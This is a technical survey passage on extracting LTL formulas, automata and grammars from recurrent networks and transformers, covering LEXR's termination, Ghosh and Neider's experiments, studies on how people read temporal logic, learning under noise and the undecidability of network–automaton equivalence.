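3. Each counterexample rules out the current conjecture permanently, along with every formula equivalent to it.
4. The alphabet is finite, so there are only finitely many formulas of size n or less.
5. Every round either ends the run or rules out at least one of these formulas, so the run must stop.

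Random tests that miss a disagreement can't prevent this, because the verifier then accepts the conjecture and the run ends early. The theorem therefore holds as stated whenever the target has an LTL formula and the solver has enough time. LEXR also never returns a formula larger than the smallest exact one.

For the target F a, the argument shows that LEXR needs at most 15 counterexamples. With three symbols and the eight operators, there are 27 formulas of size one or two, and they define only 16 different languages. The run above used three counterexamples. For F(a ∧ X b), which has size five, the same count gives a limit of about 415,000 formulas. The argument proves that a run ends, but it can't be used to predict how long the run will take. LEXR also has a time limit, after which it returns its latest conjecture without the PAC guarantee.

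Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, prove a more general termination result for any learner that always proposes a smallest hypothesis consistent with its examples, provided that only finitely many hypotheses are no larger than any given one. They point out that a learner doesn't have to prefer simple hypotheses to finish. It could instead go through all formulas in any fixed order and always propose the first one that fits. LEXR looks for small formulas because people can read them more easily, and the proof of termination is a by-product.

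The choice of region can also ensure that a run stops. The region ¬X X X X X true contains only words of up to five symbols, and a three-letter alphabet has only 363 of these, not counting the empty word. LTL can describe any finite set of words, so the loop must stop in this region for any network, although the formula may be little more than a list of words.

### Random examples instead of chosen queries

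LEXR and Bounded-L* share the same random test, but they use the network differently between tests:

| | L* with random tests | LEXR |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | smallest DFA that fits the table | smallest LTL formula that fits the examples |
| Labelled words | words L* chooses, plus counterexamples | counterexamples only |
| Work between tests | polynomial | NP-hard search |
| Limit on the number of rounds | number of states in the smallest DFA | number of LTL formulas up to the size of the smallest exact one |
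| Sure to stop if | the target is regular | the target has an LTL formula |

L* is fast because it chooses which words to query. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) points out that, without queries, finding the smallest DFA that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. LEXR has to solve this hard kind of problem in every round, but with formulas instead of DFAs.

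L* can determine which words to query because a DFA's states correspond to the Myhill–Nerode classes of its language. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* observes that words have no such direct connection to the parts of a formula. Learning a DFA and converting it into a formula isn't a simple alternative, because the DFA may define a language that LTL can't express.

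*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that every regular language has a unique smallest DFA. But a language can have several smallest formulas, such as F a ∧ F b and F b ∧ F a. More importantly, a set of examples can have several smallest formulas that mean different things, such as X a and F a in the run above. Two runs of LEXR on the same network can therefore return different formulas that are both within the error limit.

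A learner of formulas can still choose useful queries by comparing its candidates. The method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the examples. It then looks for a word on which its current conjecture and another candidate disagree, and asks for that word's label. Either label rules out one of the two formulas. In the run above, the learner could have asked about *a* as soon as it knew the labels of *ba* and *b*, since X a rejects *a* and F a accepts it. LEXR had to wait for the verifier to draw a word that exposed the error.

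In tests, this method found all 20 target formulas, which had up to seven tree nodes, using an average of 6.2 queries in addition to ten random words labelled at the start. It also tests only its final formula, so 60 random words are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. However, these experiments limited the search to formulas at most one node larger than the target, and a simulated teacher answered the queries according to an exact LTL formula. With a trained network, the size of the right formula isn't known in advance, and the network's answers may rule out every formula on the list.

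### Replacing the parts

The learner and the verifier exchange only formulas and labelled words, so a user can replace either without changing the other. The PAC guarantee holds whichever learner is used. The termination argument depends on the learner, but it still holds for others that always return a smallest fitting formula. Neider and Roy list several such learners, including Camacho and McIlraith's.

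The argument fails for a learner that tolerates errors, because such a learner can propose the same wrong formula again after seeing a counterexample. The argument also fails for Bolt, Bathie and colleagues' tool, because its formulas aren't always the smallest and could grow without limit. A run with either learner may still finish, but there is no proof that it will.

Ghosh and Neider also planned a verifier based on conformance testing, which they said would allow exact explanations. If the verifier used the W-method, the user would again have to know an upper limit on the number of states in the black box.

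The third replaceable part is the language of the explanations. Ghosh and Neider proposed using the Property Specification Language (PSL), an industrial standard that extends LTL with regular expressions. Roy, Fisman and Neider adapted the SAT-based learner to PSL in *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language*. PSL's main addition is the triggers operator, written ρ ↦ φ, where ρ is a regular expression and φ is a formula. It means that whenever the beginning of a word matches ρ, φ is true at the last position of the match. For example, (true ∘ true)\* ↦ p means that p is true at every second position. Here ∘ joins two expressions and \* allows any number of repetitions, so the expression matches beginnings of length two, four, six and so on.

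LTL can't express this property, nor can it define the words of even length. On finite words, PSL can define the latter with

(true ∘ true)\* ∘ true ↦ X true

The expression matches prefixes of odd length, and X true requires another symbol after each of them, so the word must have even length. PSL can express every regular property, so if LEXR's learner always found the smallest PSL formula, LEXR would stop for every network whose language is regular, as L* does.

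PSL formulas can also be much shorter. Roy and colleagues give a series of pairs of infinite words where the same short PSL formula distinguishes every pair, but the LTL formula needed grows without limit from one pair to the next. However, the PSL learner has a larger space of formulas to search. On 1,217 samples generated from common LTL patterns, it timed out on 38.4%, compared with 24.8% for Neider and Gavran's learner. On 390 samples generated from PSL formulas, the rates were closer, at 56.2% and 53.6%. The PSL learner recovered the exact formula behind only 40 of those 390 samples, so a more expressive language does not guarantee finding the right formula.

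## Are the formulas more accurate and easier to understand than automata?

Ghosh and Neider claim that LEXR's formulas are more accurate and easier to understand than extracted automata. In their 2020 experiments, they measured accuracy directly but assessed ease of understanding only by comparing the size of each formula with that of the automaton.

### The 2020 experiments

Ghosh and Neider trained one LSTM network on each of six languages. Three are synthetic, defined over {a, b, c} by the formulas F a, F(a ∧ X b) and G(a → X b). The others are balanced parentheses, simple email addresses and the alternating bit protocol. Each network was tiny, with three layers of ten units, and scored more than 99.9% on its test words.

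The experiments ran LEXR on 66 regions across the six networks. The baseline was Mayr and Yovine's DFA learner, modified for the comparison to handle regions. Both methods used the same random test, with ε and δ at 0.05, and had 400 seconds per run. The reported figures are averages over 250 runs. Averaging reduces the variation due to the random words but not the variation due to training, because every run for a language used the same network.

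Accuracy here means the share of words in a separate test set that the explanation labels correctly. The table shows results for two of the networks. Its last column gives the number of states in the smallest DFA for the target, assuming the network learned its language perfectly.

| Network | Region | Formula size | Formula accuracy | LEXR's time | DFA states | DFA accuracy | DFA learner's time | States needed |
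|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | true | 2.0 | 100% | 3.1 s | 2.0 | 100% | 0.3 s | 2 |
| F a | false | 1.0 | 100% | 0.9 s | 80.9 | 44.7% | time limit | 1 |
| F a | F b | 5.0 | 100% | 13.5 s | 27.3 | 98.5% | 218 s | 4 |
| F a | F ¬b | 2.0 | 100% | 3.1 s | 2.0 | 100% | 0.3 s | 2 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | true | 5.0 | 100% | 16.0 s | 3.0 | 100% | 0.4 s | 3 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | false | 1.0 | 100% | 0.9 s | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 s | 1 |
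| F(a ∧ X b) | F c | 6.9 | 56.9% | time limit | 43.7 | 99.0% | 382 s | 6 |
| F(a ∧ X b) | G a | 1.0 | 100% | 0.8 s | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 s | 1 |

LEXR did much better than the DFA learner on the network for F a with the region F b, where it returned F a ∧ F b. It did much worse on the network for F(a ∧ X b) with the region F c, where it ran out of time before reaching the right formula. The DFA learner was faster in all five rows where both methods scored 100%.

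### A probable fault in the baseline

The region "false" contains no words, so its target is empty for any network. L* should fill its first table with zeros, propose the one-state DFA that rejects everything, and pass the test. It did this in 0.3 seconds for the second network, but for the first it ran until the time limit and ended with an average of 80.9 states. L* never proposes more states than the target needs if its queries are answered correctly, so the modified learner must have received wrong answers.

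One possible fault would explain all eight rows. The learner may have taken the region into account when comparing a conjecture with the network, but ignored it when filling the table. This would make no difference if every word the network accepts is in the region, as with "true" and F ¬b. It would also make no difference for F(a ∧ X b) with the regions "false" and G a, because that network rejects the empty word and every one-letter word, so L* starts with "reject everything", which is already correct. But the network for F a accepts *a*. With the region "false", the table would then contain a 1 where it should contain a 0, and the counterexamples would contradict the table.

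Ghosh and Neider suggest a different explanation. The DFA learner scored about 45% for F a in three regions ("false", G c and G a), and they hypothesize that some languages are efficient to learn as formulas but not as DFAs. But the targets in these regions need only one, one and three states, respectively. They are among the easiest languages for L* to learn, so the results don't support the hypothesis.

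The result for F b is also doubtful. The target needs four states, but the DFA learner averaged 27.3. A network that made rare mistakes could need more than four, but the runs with the region "true" averaged exactly two states, so no such mistakes turned up there. The large automaton and the 218 seconds are therefore probably due to the fault, not to a weakness of automata.

LEXR's results are unaffected, because its learner doesn't make membership queries. The comparison is most trustworthy for the region "true", where the modification makes no difference. There the two methods were equally accurate on F a and F(a ∧ X b), and the DFAs were more accurate on G(a → X b) and balanced parentheses, so these results don't show that formulas are more accurate.

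### Easy and hard regions

On balanced parentheses, LEXR's formulas were 100% accurate in nine of the twelve regions. In six of these, the formula was "false" because the region contains no balanced words, as when every word in it begins with a closing parenthesis. In the other three, the only balanced words are those without parentheses, and LEXR's formula describes exactly those words.

The remaining three regions, including "true", contain words with properly nested parentheses. LEXR timed out on all three, and its formulas there averaged 54% accuracy. LEXR had confirmed that the network passes some basic checks but could not describe how the network handles nesting. "False" was also the answer in about a quarter of all 66 regions, and LEXR finds it easily because it has size one.

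The accuracy figures also depend on the distribution of the test words, which Ghosh and Neider don't state. If the test words were uniformly random and 20 letters long, for example, a formula that rejects every word would be 98.9% accurate for a network that had learned G(a → X b) perfectly.

LEXR's random words must have included many balanced ones, because it kept finding counterexamples until the time limit. Only 3.7% of uniformly random ten-symbol words over {l, r, a} are balanced, where l and r stand for the two parentheses and a for any other symbol. If LEXR had tested its conjectures mainly on such words or longer ones, it would often have accepted the formula "false" for the region "true". The words may have been short, or the program may have generated balanced ones deliberately.

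The code, trained networks and results are public, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the experiments or an extension of LEXR. Neider and Roy survey a dozen newer and older formula learners but don't report trying any of them in LEXR's loop.

### Networks that had not learned their task

LEXR was most informative when a network had learned something other than its intended language. The network for G(a → X b) scored 100% on its test words. Yet LEXR found a 34-letter word that the network accepts even though it contains *ac*, which the language forbids. For the region "true", LEXR returned this formula:

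G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c))

It is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), which means that every a must be followed by zero or more c's and then a b. Both versions have size seven, but the second is much easier to read. The solver minimises only size, so it doesn't favour the more readable version.

LEXR also returned a formula for the same network in the region F a. That formula simplifies to F a ∧ G(a → (a U b)), which means that the word contains an a and every run of a's ends with a b. The two formulas disagree about what the network tolerates:

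| Word | Formula for "true" | Formula for F a |
|---|---|---|
| *ab* | accept | accept |
| *acb* | accept | reject |
| *aab* | reject | accept |

All three words contain an a, so in both regions the correct label is the network's output. One of the formulas must be wrong about *acb*, and one must be wrong about *aab*. Both formulas passed the random test, which allows an error of up to 5%. The 34-letter word proves that the network breaks the intended rule, but neither formula is reliable evidence of the rule the network follows instead. Running *acb* and *aab* through the network would show which formula is right about each word.

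The email network had a similar problem, as did the one that Weiss and colleagues trained. Ghosh and Neider reduced the alphabet to four symbols, for letters, digits, the at sign and the full stop. Their network scored 99.97% on about 3,800 test words, but it accepted several words that begin with a digit and some with two at signs. For the region of words that begin with a digit, LEXR returned the formula X X X X X ∘, which means that the sixth symbol is a full stop. The formula doesn't require the first symbol to be a digit, so it accepts many words outside the region.

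In the email regions where the network misbehaved, the DFAs were more accurate than the formulas but had more than 100 states on average. Ghosh and Neider argue that a small formula can still reveal such a problem readably. It can, but so can a single wrongly accepted word, which is certain to be an error.

On the alternating bit protocol, the two methods were about equally accurate in five of the ten regions, and the DFAs were more accurate in the other five. The formulas were smaller than the DFAs in eight of the ten. The fault in the baseline may have inflated the DFAs on both of these networks, so it isn't clear how much accuracy is lost by choosing a smaller description.

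### Do people understand small formulas?

A formula's size and a DFA's number of states are not directly comparable. A three-state DFA over three letters has nine transitions to read, while F(a ∧ X b) has five sub-formulas. Ghosh and Neider justify using size by citing a general trend in the literature of treating smaller formulas as easier to interpret.

Little evidence supports that trend. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable. None of those papers had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors. The study also tested signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time limits to LTL, in an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom said they were familiar with formal methods.

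Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a formula that restricted one team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. If not, they had to say whether some plans could lose or whether no plan was possible. They answered 45% of the questions correctly on average. Half the formulas guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored about 50%.

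Participants were especially likely to fail to notice when a formula allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Siu and colleagues showed participants formulas as symbols, indented English text and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. This weakens the argument that LTL is easy to understand because it translates readily into English. The formula's complexity had no significant effect either, though participants tended to make slightly more mistakes on complex formulas. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about ones as short as LEXR's. The task was also harder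 than explaining what a formula means.

Two other studies used short LTL formulas and simpler tasks. *Little Tricky Logic* asked students and researchers to translate between English and LTL over infinite sequences. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* later gave similar questions to people who knew LTL, and asked them to compare the meaning of LTL formulas on finite and infinite sequences.

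| Version of LTL | Group | People | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | logic students | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| Infinite | researchers | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| Infinite | logic students, interviewed | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| Finite and infinite | students, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| Finite and infinite | students, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| Finite and infinite | researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics | 24 | 20% | 34% |

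The percentages are shares of answers, and the question sets differed, so small differences between groups mean little. The researchers at the symposium may also have rushed, because they had only 15 minutes. Still, experts misread roughly one short formula in six. They did better when they only had to decide whether a given sequence satisfies a formula. In the later study, the students got 2–3% of these questions wrong and the symposium researchers 8%.

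The mistakes mostly concern operators that LEXR uses. In the earlier study, half of the first group of students and nine of the eleven interviewed students believed that *a* U *b* can be true even if *b* never occurs. Others thought that *a* must stop being true when *b* becomes true. People also read a formula about the first position as if it began with G.

People make further mistakes when they interpret formulas over finite words. Greenman and colleagues asked people to describe G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)). Each red requires another red two positions later, so no finite word that contains red satisfies the formula. Seven answers missed this, including one that said the word needs at least three positions.

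Ghosh and Neider themselves may have misread one of LEXR's formulas. In one region of the alternating bit protocol, LEXR returned ¬(msg0 ∨ (msg1 ∨ (ack0 ∨ ack1))), which they describe as equivalent to "false". The alphabet has only these four symbols, so the formula is false on every non-empty word. But LEXR's learner looks for the smallest formula that fits, and this one has size eight, while "false" has size one. The learner probably returned the longer formula because the network accepts the empty word. If the program treats the empty word as having no symbol at the first position, the formula is true on that word and means "the word is empty".

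Other notations may be easier to use than LTL. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, had 215 people write specifications in three notations: LTL, an event-processing language, and property specification patterns, which are ready-made templates for common temporal rules. People wrote more correct specifications with the patterns than with LTL. Czepa and Zdun, in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compare how well people understand the same three notations. Training may help too. *LTL Tutor*, from the brownplt group at Brown University, gives learners exercises aimed at the misconceptions these studies found.

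None of these studies asked people to read automata. They show that short formulas are harder to read than their size suggests, but a DFA for the same language could be harder still. Testing whether LEXR's formulas are easier to understand than DFAs would require giving people a formula or a DFA for the same network and asking them to predict which new words the network accepts.

### Explaining the verdict on one word

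Even a reader who understands a formula may not see why it is false on a particular word. *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025) describes this problem in software testing, where a tool reports that a formula is false and the user must compare it with the recorded events to work out why. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two kinds of explanation for such verdicts.

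Their definitions cover sequences in which several events can happen at once. With one symbol per position, an explanation can be a set of positions:

- An abductive explanation is a set of positions whose symbols guarantee the verdict, however the other symbols change.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of positions where changing the symbols can reverse the verdict, while the other symbols stay the same.

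Both must be minimal, which means that no position can be left out. For the formula F(a ∧ X b) and three-letter words over {a, b, c}, the explanations are:

| Word | Verdict | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cab* | true | {2, 3} | {2} and {3} |
| *acb* | false | {2} | {2} |
| *ccc* | false | {2} and {1, 3} | {1, 2} and {2, 3} |

In *cab*, the a and b in positions 2 and 3 guarantee that the formula is true, and changing either can make it false. In *ccc*, the c in position 2 is enough to make the formula false, because any *ab* in a three-letter string must include position 2. The c's in positions 1 and 3 together are also enough. Making the formula true requires putting *ab* in positions 1 and 2 or in positions 2 and 3.

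Every abductive explanation shares at least one position with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, one could reverse the verdict by changing the contrastive positions while keeping all the abductive ones fixed, which contradicts the definition. Fionda and colleagues prove the stronger result that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. This lets them use existing solver techniques to list both kinds. They tested their method on real event logs.

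The main example is a delivery robot that must eventually serve every request and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. In a two-step recording, the robot receives a request at both steps, never delivers, and has a low battery at the second step. The low battery alone is an abductive explanation for why the recording breaks the rules, because there is no next step in which to charge. One contrastive explanation is to remove the low battery and add a delivery at the second step. The definitions keep the recording's length fixed, which excludes the more natural remedy of adding a third step in which the robot delivers and charges.

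These methods explain the formula's verdict, which may differ from the network's. A contrastive explanation is easy to check because one membership query shows whether the suggested change also reverses the network's verdict. An abductive explanation requires a query for every way of filling in the remaining positions. For {2, 3} in *cab*, that is three queries, but with ten positions left to fill, it is 59,049.

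## What happens when no automaton or formula fits the network?

L* is guaranteed to finish only if the network's language is regular, and LEXR is guaranteed to finish only if LTL can define the target. Training doesn't ensure either condition. When a network meets neither, a user can measure how wrong the last conjecture is, treat the mismatch as noise, or look for a more expressive kind of description.

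### How far each kind of description reaches

Each kind of description in this table can define everything that the kinds above it can, and more.

| Description | A language it can define | Why the kind above can't |
|---|---|---|
| LTL formula | words that contain *ab* | |
| DFA | words with an even number of a's | LTL can't count in twos |
| Visibly pushdown grammar | balanced parentheses | a DFA has a fixed number of states, but nesting has no limit |
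| Context-free grammar | equally many a's on each side of a single b | the same symbol would have to both open and close |
| Computer program | some a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | a grammar can match two of the counts but not all three |

A two-state DFA recognises the words with an even number of a's by switching state at every a. LTL can't define this language, even for words made only of a's, where every position looks the same except that X is false at the last one. Nested X's reach n positions ahead when there are n of them, so a formula with n nested X's has the same truth value on every word of more than n a's. The correct value, however, alternates with each added a. A formula that is correct on every word of up to 20 a's therefore needs at least 19 nested X's, and LEXR has already timed out on a formula of size eight. As Roy and colleagues point out, the same limit rules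 out counting in threes, fours or any other fixed step.

A recurrent network that stores its numbers with unlimited precision can in theory carry out any computation. The proof writes a stack of binary digits as a fraction in base four, which fits in a single unit of the network, and two such stacks are enough to imitate any program. With limited precision, GRUs and simple recurrent networks with the ReLU activation (which turns negative numbers into zero) recognise only regular languages, while LSTMs can also count. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) review these results in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

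Every recurrent network on a real computer has finitely many states, because its state occupies a fixed number of bits. An LSTM's counter, for example, must eventually overflow. An equivalent DFA therefore exists, but a state of ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible values, so knowing that the DFA exists doesn't help anyone find one they can read.

### Conjectures that keep growing

As described earlier, L* never runs out of counterexamples on balanced parentheses. The smallest DFA that is correct up to depth d has d + 2 states, one for each number of open parentheses from 0 to d and one dead end. LTL can also define balanced parentheses up to any fixed depth, so LEXR faces a similar series of ever larger formulas.

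In a 2024 thesis, Zuurmond found that L* with random tests learned regular languages accurately from recurrent networks but did poorly on context-free ones. Zuurmond attributed the poor results to the approximate equivalence queries.

The growing series of automata can itself be useful. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, look for the pattern by which each automaton extends the previous one, express it as rules, and convert the rules into a context-free grammar. The grammar describes nesting of any depth, although L* produced only the first few automata. It can also be more accurate than the network on correct sentences, since the network's accuracy falls as nesting gets deeper and matching symbols move further apart.

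For any fixed distribution D, some automaton or formula is within ε of the network, although Mayr warns that there may be none, as do Ghosh and Neider. Some finite set of words has a total probability above 1 − ε, so a description that lists the words in that set accepted by the network, and rejects everything else, has an error below ε. The list may be very long, so the practical question is whether a small description comes close enough. For example, if D makes every length from 0 to 20 equally likely over a three-letter alphabet, and all words of the same length equally likely, covering 95% of the probability takes more than a billion words.

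### What a failed test is worth

When Bounded-L* or LEXR stops at a limit, the usual PAC guarantee doesn't apply, but the number of disagreements in the last test still limits how large the error is likely to be. Suppose the conjecture and the network disagreed on k of r random words. With confidence 1 − δ, the conjecture's error is then at most

ε′ = (ln C(r,k) − ln δ) / (r − k)

where C(r,k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of r. The reasoning is as follows:

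1. If there are at most k disagreements, then some set of r − k words contains none.
2. If the error is p, any particular set of r − k words contains no disagreement with probability (1 − p)^(r−k), which is at most e^(−p(r−k)).
3. There are C(r,k) such sets, so the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at most C(r,k)·e^(−p(r−k)).
4. If p is greater than ε′, this probability is less than δ.

The first-round test with ε = δ = 0.05 uses 74 words and gives these limits:

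| Disagreements | ε′ | Limit from an exact binomial calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

Ghosh and Neider print the denominator as r − 1, but the derivation requires r − k, as in Mayr's thesis, because only the words without a disagreement contribute to the exponent. The two denominators are the same when k = 1, but when k = 5, using r − 1 gives 0.27 instead of 0.28. This slip matters little here because the formula already overstates the error. The exact calculation, which a statistics package can do, gives a much tighter limit.

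Mayr also considers how large a test must be to tolerate k disagreements at the original ε and δ. With both at 0.05, a test needs 163 words to tolerate one disagreement and 611 to tolerate five. The growing tests reach these sizes in rounds 8 and 40. In earlier rounds, the formula can give a limit too high to be useful, or even above 1.

The verifier has to finish the test instead of stopping at the first counterexample, because otherwise k is unknown. The confidence also refers to that one test, whereas the ordinary PAC guarantee covers all the rounds of a run. It is simpler to draw a fresh sample after learning has stopped. By Hoeffding's inequality, 18,445 new words are enough to estimate the error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Testing that many words takes very little time on a small network.

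### Treating the misfit as noise

A network may follow a simple rule almost everywhere but break it on a few scattered words. The user would then probably prefer the simple rule to an exact description. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested whether learning from queries can recover such a rule in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2024). They generated random DFAs with 20 to 60 states, altered which words the DFAs accepted, and ran KV, a relative of L\*, on the result with random tests and a limit of 250 rounds. The random words averaged 99 symbols.

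They compared three main kinds of disturbance. The first reverses the verdict on each word with a small probability. The second changes each letter with a small probability before the DFA reads the word. In both cases, the device always gives the same verdict on the same word, so repeating a query doesn't help. The third is deterministic. Each letter raises or lowers a counter by a fixed amount, and the device accepts every word that leaves the counter at zero or below, in addition to the words the DFA accepts.

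| Disturbance | Share of words disturbed | Learned DFA's error against the original DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts | 1% | 12.6% |
| Reversed verdicts | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| Reversed verdicts | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| Changed letters | 0.92% | 5.4% |
| Changed letters | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Changed letters | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Counter | 0.14% | 0.21% |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% |

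The learner filtered out random noise only when there was little of it. With 0.1% of verdicts reversed, the learned DFA was on average more than ten times as close to the original as the noisy device was. Above about 0.25%, the learned DFA was farther from the original than the noisy device was. The learner treats every reversed verdict that the test finds as a counterexample and adds a state to account for it. In a related run with 1% of verdicts reversed, the learned DFAs averaged 183 states.

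With the counter, by contrast, the learned DFA was further from the original than the disturbed device was, no matter how rarely the counter had an effect. The learned DFA was also usually closer to the device than to the original, so the learner was partly learning the counter.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to structure. A counter can be written as a short program, but they prove that reversing verdicts at random almost surely produces a language that no program can list. This is because there are countably many programs, and the probability that a random language matches any given program's language on the first n words shrinks towards zero as n grows. Changing letters at random has the same result, provided the DFA meets a mild condition.

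A network is a program, so its mistakes are always structured in this sense, but the learner may still filter them out. In the experiments, it filtered out noise from a computer's random number generator, which is also a program. The more useful distinction is probably whether a few extra states can capture part of the mistakes. For example, the learner will begin to reproduce mistakes that depend on how many a's the network has read, but it may ignore scattered ones. Ye and colleagues leave the test on recurrent networks to future work.

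They also show how to get a smaller automaton. Under noise, the learner rarely passed its test, so it usually ran until the round limit and returned a DFA about twice the size of the original. They therefore saved a conjecture every ten rounds and returned the smallest one that was close to the final DFA. With 0.1% of verdicts reversed, this cut the average size from 67 states to 45 without losing accuracy. The same method would suit a network whose automata keep growing long after their error levels off.

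Test word length also mattered. At that noise level, the learner did best with words averaging 99 to 199 symbols. Ye and colleagues suggest that shorter words don't reveal enough differences between languages, while much longer ones lead the learner to fit the noise.

### Why nobody has an exact equivalence test

Marzouk (2020) notes in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that a program can compare two DFAs in polynomial time. Comparing an automaton with a network can be harder. Marzouk and de la Higuera study networks and automata that give each word a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such an automaton is equivalent to such a network when the network has one hidden layer, ReLU activations and unlimited precision.

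The proof uses words over the single symbol a. For any program, one can build a network that carries out one step of the program per symbol. While the program runs, the network gives "another a" and "end of the word" a probability of one half each, so the word with n a's has probability 1/2^(n+1). If the program halts, the probabilities change. An automaton with one state gives the same probabilities as the running network, so the network and the automaton are equivalent exactly if the program never halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so no algorithm can decide whether such networks and automata are equivalent. No algorithm can compute a distance between them either, because the distance would be zero only if they were equivalent.

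The argument also applies to acceptors. If the classifier accepts once the program has halted, then checking whether the network is equivalent to "reject everything" again means determining whether the program runs forever.

Limiting the comparison to words of up to m symbols makes it decidable but still "EXP-hard", meaning the worst case takes exponential time. The time is exponential only in the number of digits of m. Over a one-letter alphabet there are only m + 1 such words, so a computer can try them all if m is a thousand. For larger alphabets, the number of words is a bigger obstacle in practice.

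If the network's word probabilities add up to 1, however, Marzouk and de la Higuera show that an algorithm can decide whether the network and the automaton ever differ by more than c on a word. The algorithm compares them one word at a time until the words it has checked account for at least 1 − c of the probability under both. No remaining word can have a probability above c under either, so the two cannot differ by more than c on any of those words.

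With a limit on word length, this problem is NP-hard, even for LSTMs, GRUs and networks that store each number in two bits. But the network in the proof has two units and ignores what it has read, so all the difficulty comes from the automaton, which can follow several paths through the same word. The proof therefore doesn't show that it is hard to compare a network with a deterministic automaton, the kind L* produces.

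These are worst-case results, and the first one assumes unlimited precision. They rule out an equivalence test that works for every network, but an exact answer may still be possible for a particular one.

### Grammars for nested words

A pushdown automaton can keep track of any depth of nesting because it has a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. In a visibly pushdown automaton, each symbol always has the same effect on the stack. Push symbols, such as opening parentheses, add an item, pop symbols, such as closing parentheses, remove one, and internal symbols leave the stack unchanged. The user normally has to specify each symbol's type.

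Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025), in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars*, use this to learn from recorded words with an ordinary DFA learner. They discard words with unmatched symbols and label every pop symbol with the push symbol it matches. Their simplified stack stores only push symbols, which reduces expressive power, although they say it doesn't. For example, the letter after each closing parenthesis might have to repeat the letter before the matching opening one, as in *a(b()b)a*. The label records only that the match was an opening parenthesis, and a DFA can't store an unlimited number of letters.

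A tree avoids this problem because it keeps matching symbols together. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore turn each word into a tree and learn an automaton that reads trees. A word is well formed if every push symbol has a matching pop symbol and vice versa. The encoding has three rules:

- The empty word becomes a leaf, written □.
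- An internal symbol becomes a node with one branch, which encodes the rest of the word.
- A push symbol becomes a node with two branches. The left branch encodes everything between the push symbol and its matching pop symbol. The right branch is a node for the pop symbol, and what follows the pop symbol hangs below it.

Take the word *aabb*, where a is a push symbol and b a pop symbol. The first a matches the last b, with *ab* between them and nothing afterwards. The tree is:

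```
a
├── a
│   ├── □
│   └── b
│       └── □
└── b
    └── □
```

Reading the symbols from the top down, left branch first, gives *aabb* again.

A tree automaton starts at the leaves and works upwards, giving each node a state that depends on its symbol and the states directly below it. Two states are enough for balanced parentheses, with *a* for an opening parenthesis and *b* for a closing one. A leaf gets the state "balanced". A *b* above a "balanced" node gets the state "closing". An *a* gets the state "balanced" if its left branch is "balanced" and its right branch is "closing". The automaton rejects a tree with any other combination. Otherwise, it accepts the tree if the top node is "balanced". These three rules work at any depth. In the tree for *aabb*, for example, the inner *a* is "balanced", so the outer *a* is too.

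An existing extension of L* learns tree automata. The rows of its table are trees, and the columns are trees with a gap where a row's tree can be inserted. To answer a membership query, the learner converts the tree back to a word and runs the network on it. A final step turns the tree automaton into a grammar. To find counterexamples, Barbot and colleagues combine random sampling with A* search, which explores the most promising options first. The A* search uses the network's internal state, so it works only for recurrent networks.

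da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with a random test on trees in November 2026. The new method needs only accept-or-reject verdicts, so it also works on transformers. They also describe V-Star, by Xiaodong Jia and Gang Tan, which infers the nesting structure itself from program inputs such as JSON and XML.

### A perfect grammar for a faulty transformer

The learner can build trees that don't encode any well-formed word. For example, if the right branch of the top node in the tree above were a leaf, the tree would spell *aab*, in which one *a* has no match. Barbot and colleagues' learner treats every such tree as rejected without querying the network. This is correct if the network's language is visibly pushdown in their sense, but the learner will never detect any ill-formed words that the network accepts.

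da Silva and Yovine checked this in two ways. The first left the learner unchanged but ran the network on each ill-formed word that came up, and recorded the verdict. The second passed those verdicts on to the learner. It still answered "reject" for trees that have the wrong shape but spell a well-formed word, since the correctly shaped tree already covers that word.

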